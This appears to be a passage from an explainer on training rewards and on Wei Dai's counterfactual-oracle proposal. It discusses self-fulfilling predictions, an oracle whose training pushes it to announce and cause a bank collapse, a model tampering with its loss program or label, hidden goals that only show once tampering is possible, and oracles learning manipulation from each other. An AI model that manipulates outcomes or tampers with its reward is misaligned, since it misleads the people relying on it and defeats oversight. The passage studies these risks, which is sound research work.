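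The gains are unreliable, though. In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Coin-toss rewards also made Chaudhry's model much worse at its number-processing task. But Llama improved by 15 points on MATH-500 with majority voting, so agreement seems to carry information. It is hard to say how much of Qwen's gain comes from the votes.

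### Whether a stored label is safe from gaming

All three substitutes give the learner a judge whose errors it can exploit. Wei Dai argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) that a learner scored against stored labels has no such judge to exploit. The argument concerns an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. One worry about oracles is the self-confirming prediction. If an oracle announces that a bank will collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

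Dai proposes picking some questions at random for training. On those, nobody sees the oracle's answer. Someone produces the label without any influence from the oracle, and a program computes a simple distance between the answer and the label. Dai reasons that if only this program reads the answer, the oracle can't gain reward by flattering a judge or making a self-fulfilling prediction. The oracle also can't tell in advance which questions are for training, so it can't behave well only on those.

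Abram Demski, another writer on AI alignment, drew the distinction differently. His category covers learning in which the learner finds out what it should have output, and the update moves it towards a version that would have output that. Reinforcement learning instead searches for whatever raises the reward. Demski's category is wider than supervised learning because it includes models that learn to predict unlabelled data.

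Suppose the oracle publishes a probability q that the bank will collapse, and customers react so strongly that q becomes the true probability. An update from the label moves q towards what happened, but because collapses happen with probability q, the update doesn't change q on average. If the oracle instead tries out different predictions and learns from a reward of minus the squared error, its average reward is −q(1 − q), which is −0.24 at q = 0.6 and −0.09 at q = 0.9. Training therefore pushes an oracle that starts at 0.6 towards announcing certain collapse, and so towards causing it.

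The label doesn't make the oracle harmless in this example, because nothing moves q back towards a safe value. Demski also notes that such a learner may never settle when predictions affect outcomes. For example, if drivers avoid any road where the oracle predicts a jam, its forecasts can keep cycling. He described himself as very uncertain about the whole subject.

Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that the distance program is a physical system, so a capable enough oracle might interfere with it. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't train the oracle to do this. The danger would come from a model that had acquired a goal during training such as making the computed loss small. Dai agreed that training can't distinguish that model from one whose goal is accurate answers, because the two behave identically until there is a chance to tamper. Even a model whose goal is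 a small distance could achieve it by changing the label.

Dai later revised the claim. A distance is usually simpler to compute than a reward, and so harder to hack, but he no longer thought designers should rely on that for safety. He still held that supervised learning, because it doesn't explore, can't stumble on a hack and have training reinforce it. There, any attempt at hacking has to come from the model's own goals, whereas in reinforcement learning it can also come from the training process. A distance-based reward therefore gives less protection against hacking than a label, even with the same formula, because the learner still explores.

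Even a perfectly secure program will train the oracle to give wrong answers if the label is wrong. The label may also not be independent of oracles' answers. One reply to Dai describes a scenario in which several companies each run such an oracle and hide its answers on different, randomly chosen questions. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the public can still read the others' answers, and these influence the events that determine the first oracle's label. The oracles could then learn manipulative predictions from each other.

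Majority voting breaks the same condition within a single model. The reward is a very simple distance, 1 if an answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. But the label is the model's own most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake, even without tampering with the reward.
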